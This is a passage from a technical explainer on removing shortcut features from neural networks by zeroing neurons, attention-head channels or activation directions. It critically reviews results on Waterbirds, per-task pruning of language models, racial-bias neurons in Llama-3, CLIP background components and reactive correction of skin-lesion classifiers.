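| Empty lake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The classifier's answer then depends on how the engineer treats the water unit.

| Water unit | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Empty lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | waterbird (wrong) | waterbird | lake |
| Zeroed for every class | landbird | waterbird | waterbird (wrong) |
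| Cut off from "waterbird" only | lake (wrong) | waterbird | lake |
| Cut off from both bird classes | landbird | waterbird | lake |
| Zeroed when the first answer is a bird | landbird | waterbird | lake |

Zeroing the unit for every class makes the model classify the landbird correctly but misclassify the lake. Disconnecting the unit only from "waterbird" leaves it supporting "lake", so the model labels the landbird a lake. Disconnecting it from both bird classes makes all three predictions correct, but the margin for the waterbird falls from 2.3 to 0.5 because water now raises only the "lake" score.

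Zeroing for one task would also work if people used the network to name birds on some occasions and landscapes on others. The engineer would keep the original weights and a list of units to switch off for birds, which takes up 256 bytes for a layer of 2,048 units. But this requires knowing the task before the network runs, which is impossible here because "lake" is one of the possible answers.

In this example, zeroing the unit only when water is present gives the same result as zeroing it permanently, because the unit is already at zero on every other image. For a different result, the condition has to include something else, such as the class the network first predicts. Detecting the shortcut helps when the unit or direction also varies on images without the shortcut, as entangled units and directions do.

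### Pruning a language model for one task

The most extensive results for zeroing neurons one task at a time come from Ali, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*. They suspected that some neurons make a model confident for reasons that don't carry over to the task at hand. Their method looks for such neurons among those that contribute most to the model's answers:

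1. Draw ten questions at random from the task's training data.
2. For each question, find the word to which the model gives the highest score, whether or not it is the right answer. Use integrated gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron adds to that score, and average over the ten questions.
3. In one layer, zero the 5 per cent of neurons with the highest averages and measure accuracy on the ten questions. Repeat with 10 per cent, 15 per cent and so on, up to 40.
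4. Do the same for every other layer, and keep the layer and share that give the highest accuracy.

Like Liu and colleagues' score, this average estimates the effect of zeroing one neuron alone. A neuron that supports correct answers without relying on a shortcut scores as high as one that exploits a shortcut, so only the accuracy search in the last two steps can distinguish them. Unlike the scoring, the search requires the correct answers to the ten questions.

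The table shows test accuracy in per cent before and after pruning, with a separate pruned model for each task.

| Task | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 63.1 → 63.8 | 59.3 → 61.0 | 66.7 → 69.6 | 65.7 → 70.5 |
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9 → 49.7 | 63.5 → 66.8 | 60.7 → 62.7 | 70.2 → 74.6 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative) | 88.6 → 93.5 | 88.9 → 92.1 | 88.0 → 92.4 | 87.6 → 90.4 |
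| SST-5 (five grades of sentiment) | – | 48.8 → 50.7 | 45.7 → 48.2 | 42.5 → 52.9 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 70.5 → 78.1 | 75.2 → 82.4 | 86.1 → 87.7 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| Balanced COPA (likelier cause or effect) | 70.8 → 74.4 | 88.8 → 95.2 | 93.2 → 95.4 | 96.8 → 97.4 |

Accuracy rose in all 23 cases. The smallest gain, on Balanced COPA with Qwen2.5, was three questions out of 500, but most were much larger. Random pruning barely changed the accuracy of the three newer models and lowered Llama 2's score on Balanced COPA by 4.8 points. In eight other languages, Llama 2 gained up to 6.2 points on a version of COPA, with no change in Thai and very small gains in Swahili and Tamil, where its accuracy was close to chance.

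Ten questions are very few for choosing among 256 combinations of 32 layers and eight shares. Accuracy on ten questions can take only eleven values, so many combinations must tie. The results were still fairly stable. Across five random samples of ten questions, Llama 3.1's accuracy on BoolQ averaged 82.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. The exact share also mattered little, since any share from 10 to 35 per cent brought accuracy above 80 per cent.

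It is less certain that the pruned neurons carried shortcuts. Ali and colleagues measured overall accuracy, not accuracy in groups where a known cue misleads. On BoolQ, the method reached its highest accuracy, 85.3 per cent, when the model had already answered all ten sample questions correctly. If the same ten questions were also used to choose the layer and the share of neurons to prune, no pruned version could score higher than the original on them, and the search could only reject harmful versions. When the ten questions were ones the model had got wrong, accuracy on SST-2 fell from the unpruned model's 88.9 per cent to 87.5 per cent, even though a misleading shortcut should be easiest to find in such errors.

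As with COAR's repair of the Waterbirds network, some of the gain may instead come from correcting a general bias toward one answer, such as "no" rather than "yes".

The table also doesn't show what a model pruned for one task loses on another, because each model was tested only on the task it was pruned for. The loss could be large. On BoolQ, zeroing 35 per cent of a layer, or about 5,000 neurons, worked best for Llama 3.1, and the method removes the neurons with the most influence. By comparison, Martra and colleagues zeroed at most 20 neurons in the tests where a language model kept nearly all its general ability. Until someone tests the pruned models on other tasks, the safe way to use this method is to restore the neurons whenever the task changes.

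### Racial bias from one setting to another

Neurons identified in one setting may be the wrong ones to zero in another, even when the same cue misleads the model in both. *Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer the seller of a product, and varying only whether the name was associated with Black or white Americans. The model suggested lower prices for Black-associated names.

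They measured bias as the difference between the mean answers for the two sets of names, divided by the pooled standard deviation, so a negative value means lower prices for Black-associated names. They multiplied each neuron's activation by its outgoing weights, ranked the neurons separately for each set of names, and zeroed those in the top 40 per cent for Black-associated names but outside the top 35 per cent for white-associated ones. For comparison, they also zeroed attention heads that attended strongly to the name. The table shows average bias over ten products.

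| How they chose what to zero | Neurons | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing zeroed | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| On the same product | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Selected for all nine other products | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Selected in all nine prompts about services, activities and finance | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Zeroing neurons chosen on the same product removed the bias almost completely. Zeroing those chosen on other products removed about two thirds of it, and zeroing those chosen in other settings removed a little over a third. Zeroing attention heads chosen in other settings had almost no effect. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in context-specific ways. They argue that the law should place some responsibility on whoever deploys a model for a particular purpose, since its developer can't remove the bias for every use in advance.

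The fall in effectiveness probably overstates how specific the neurons are. A neuron counted as general only if it was selected for all nine prompts, which leaves far fewer neurons to zero than a single prompt does. Some of the remaining bias may be due to zeroing fewer neurons. Zeroing the same number in each condition would separate the two effects.

The selection rule also selects neurons that rank the same for both sets of names. A neuron that ranks at 37 per cent for both is inside the top 40 per cent and outside the top 35 per cent, so the rule selects it. If the two rankings were identical, the rule would still select 5 per cent of all neurons. The rule also makes the overlap between settings hard to interpret. Between 12 and 16 per cent of the neurons selected for a prompt about another subject were also selected for a purchase. The overlap expected by chance equals the share of neurons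 that the rule selects for purchases, which can be from 5 to 40 per cent.

At least 98 per cent of the pruned models' answers were still plausible prices, meaning numbers within the original model's range. This check is much narrower than a test of general ability, and it wouldn't show whether a model had lost other knowledge that depends on the same neurons, such as knowledge about Black history.

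### Background components in CLIP

CLIP can be used for even more tasks than an ordinary image classifier because it has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image and a set of written class names into vectors, then picks the name whose vector is closest in direction to the image's. The same network can therefore sort birds for one user and landscapes for another without further training. On Waterbirds, CLIP relies on the background even though it was never trained on that data set.

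Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) matched the outputs of CLIP's attention heads with written descriptions. They found that some heads specialised in properties such as colour, number or geographic location, and removed heads that responded to the background. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, divided the heads into smaller pieces. The matrix *W* through which a head passes information on is a sum:

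*W* = the sum of *σᵢuᵢvᵢ*ᵀ.

For each *i*, the head measures how much of its input lies along the singular vector *uᵢ* of *W* and writes that amount, scaled by *σᵢ*, along the matching singular vector *vᵢ*. Setting *σᵢ* to zero removes this contribution and leaves the rest of the head intact.

Gentile and colleagues studied the last four layers of a CLIP model, which together have 64 heads with 64 channels each, or 4,096 channels. They described each channel's output direction as a mixture of five concepts from a large vocabulary. One mixture, for example, combined "ocean beach", "surf culture" and three places in California. To choose which channels to remove without labeling images, they had a language model, GPT-5-mini, rate from 1 to 5 how closely each description related to background or location. They then zeroed every channel rated 3 or more.

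| Zeroed in CLIP | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random channels, same number | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Background heads, as Gandelsman and colleagues chose them | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background channels | 82.7% | 70.6% |

The result for heads comes from Gentile and colleagues, who repeated the earlier ablation with zero as the replacement value. The random control shows that the choice of channels matters. The advantage of channels over whole heads is much less certain because it is only 2.6 points, and the standard error of worst-group accuracy is about 1.8 points if that group has 642 images, as in the official test set.

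In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed directions from CLIP's final image vector instead. They found 50 directions that together describe most of the variation between images, and rotated them so that each image depended strongly on only a few. They compared these directions with captions that named a bird and a background. If the captions that best matched a direction shared a background but named different birds, they treated it as a background direction and set its coefficient to zero.

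Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 38.1 to 60.7 per cent, and average accuracy rose from 84.8 to 89.6 per cent. Rebuilding the vectors from all 50 directions, background included, gave only 39.0 per cent in the worst group, so nearly all the gain came from removing the background. Ahsan and colleagues' autoencoder experiment lacked this control. The averages aren't comparable with those for channels and heads because the CLIP models differ. Zhao and colleagues also list 4,795 Waterbirds images, which is the size of the training set, where most birds appear against matching backgrounds.

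In their test on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, removing directions associated with camera location raised accuracy from 6.2 to 18.8 per cent. But recall, the share of a class's images that the model identifies, averaged only 0.6 per cent over the classes. A model that gave the same answer to every photograph would average 1/182, or 0.55 per cent. The gain in accuracy therefore probably comes from a shift towards a common class rather than better recognition of animals.

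These experiments did not test single neurons. A head is a whole component with many internal dimensions, and a singular vector or concept direction can involve every coordinate. The experiments show that an engineer can find the background in CLIP along directions that match written descriptions, and can remove enough of it to help the worst group. They don't show that the background sits in separate neurons, or how well zeroing neurons would have worked. Shah and colleagues came closer to zeroing neurons when they zeroed 300 rows of weights in CLIP, but the shortcut there was written words rather than the background.

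The Waterbirds results also can't show how much the edits harm CLIP's performance on other tasks, because every class is a type of bird. Someone sorting holiday photographs, for example, needs the channel for "ocean beach". Since the edit is only a list of channels, an engineer could apply it when classifying birds and undo it for tasks that need those channels. Gentile and colleagues tried a milder adjustment for individual tasks, strengthening or weakening each channel according to how well its description matched the names of the classes. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures.

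### Correcting one class

When all classes belong to the same task, an engineer can subtract a shortcut unit's contribution from the score of the class it wrongly supports and leave the other scores unchanged.

If the contribution is positive, the correction can only change answers from the corrected class to another class, so it can't add new cases where the network mistakes a lake for a waterbird. It can cause new errors only on images that show the corrected class and that the network recognised only with the shortcut's help. Zeroing the unit for all 1,000 classes doesn't guarantee this. EvA, which cuts units off class by class, doesn't either, because it retrains the remaining weights.

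Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, showed that ImageNet classifiers have many shortcuts tied to particular classes. They searched for these shortcuts with a form of principal component analysis, which finds combinations of neurons rather than single ones, and then confirmed that the shortcut alone was enough to make a network predict the class. From these cases they built Spurious ImageNet, a test set that measures how much any ImageNet classifier relies on these shortcuts. Their repair, SpuFix, reduces this reliance without retraining or additional labels.

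### Correcting only some inputs

A correction can also be applied only to some inputs. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) motivates this with the example of a network that recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles in show-jumping photographs. Suppressing stripes for every input would stop the network from telling zebras from horses.

They suppress a direction in a layer's activations rather than a neuron. Let *v* be a direction of length 1 that represents the shortcut, *x* the activations on an image, and *z* the average activations on images without the shortcut. The corrected activations are

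*x* − *v*(*v*ᵀ(*x* − *z*)).

This moves the activations along *v* to their average value and leaves all other directions unchanged, so it is mean ablation applied to a direction. The network first runs without the correction, and runs again with it only if a condition holds. Bareeva and colleagues tried two conditions. One is that the network predicted a class the shortcut is known to favour, and the other is that a separate detector found the shortcut in the image.

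The researchers tested this on ISIC photographs with three shortcuts: plasters, marks drawn on the skin, and light reflections. Each cell below gives accuracy on images without these shortcuts, then accuracy on images with an added reflection.

| Correction applied | ResNet-18 | VGG16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 83.3% / 50.1% | 79.5% / 20.1% | 85.3% / 57.9% |
| Always | 61.0% / 45.1% | 63.8% / 56.8% | 51.5% / 51.7% |
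| When the predicted class is one the shortcut favours | 83.3% / 59.5% | 78.2% / 47.7% | 78.6% / 65.7% |
| When the detector finds the shortcut | 83.0% / 46.2% | 79.2% / 27.6% | 83.5% / 59.8% |
| When both conditions hold | 83.0% / 50.3% | 79.2% / 27.4% | 84.4% / 63.0% |

Permanent suppression severely reduced the performance of all three networks on images without the shortcuts. EfficientNet-B0's F1 score fell from 82.0 to 8.5 per cent, possibly because it gave nearly every image the same diagnosis. A network that always gave the most common diagnosis would have an accuracy of 51.5 per cent and almost exactly the same F1 score as EfficientNet-B0, when F1 is averaged with equal weight across the eight diagnoses.

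The cause appears to be entanglement. Pale skin and white patches also activated the direction for reflections, so suppressing it removed information about the skin. Applying the correction selectively avoided most of the damage but often left more of the shortcut in place. On images with added reflections, VGG16 did much better with permanent suppression than with suppression triggered by the detector, which can miss a shortcut. For all three networks, triggering suppression by the predicted class worked better on these images than using the detector.

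That ranking doesn't hold everywhere, because the safer condition depends on what else the direction represents. In an experiment with artificial birds, Bareeva and colleagues added a green box to some training images of one class and labelled those images as the other class. In a ResNet-18, the direction for the box was entangled with features of the second class. Correcting whenever the network predicted that class lowered accuracy on images without a box from 98.8 to 40.1 per cent, as did permanent suppression. When the detector triggered the correction instead, accuracy on those images was 97.6 per cent, and accuracy on images with a box rose from 12.1 to 97.0 per cent.

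A shortcut can also be suppressed by place, so that a filter stays active on the bird and falls silent on the water. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, did this by comparing three networks: the biased one, a reference network trained on balanced data, and a network trained to recognise the shortcut itself. For each image, they mapped the regions that mattered to each network's prediction. Regions where the biased network resembled the shortcut network, after allowing for the reference network, counted as shortcut regions. A similar comparison with the reference network gave the task regions. They then multiplied the biased network's internal activations at each position by

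(1 − shortcut value) × (1 + task value),

where both values lie between 0 and 1. The factor ranges from 0, which silences a position, to 2, which doubles it.

The best results mostly came from maps averaged over groups of images with similar patterns. For an image transformer on a version of Waterbirds, the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups fell by 9.7 points from 41.6, and overall accuracy rose by 3.7 points. Randomly shuffling the map of shortcut regions before suppressing them widened the gap by 7.1 points, so the location mattered. Suppressing shortcut regions without strengthening task regions was unreliable on skin lesions and on tissue samples from several hospitals. In these images, the cue may be a difference in colour, staining or resolution that affects the whole image, leaving no separate region to suppress.

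A practical drawback of this repair is that it needs a reference network trained on balanced data. For Waterbirds, Achara and colleagues needed 10,000 balanced images to build one, and its gap between groups was only 6 points. The biased network's gap was still about 24 points after five rounds of correction, so an engineer with that much balanced data would do better to use the reference network. The maps are more useful for finding which parts of an image cause a network's errors than for correcting the network.
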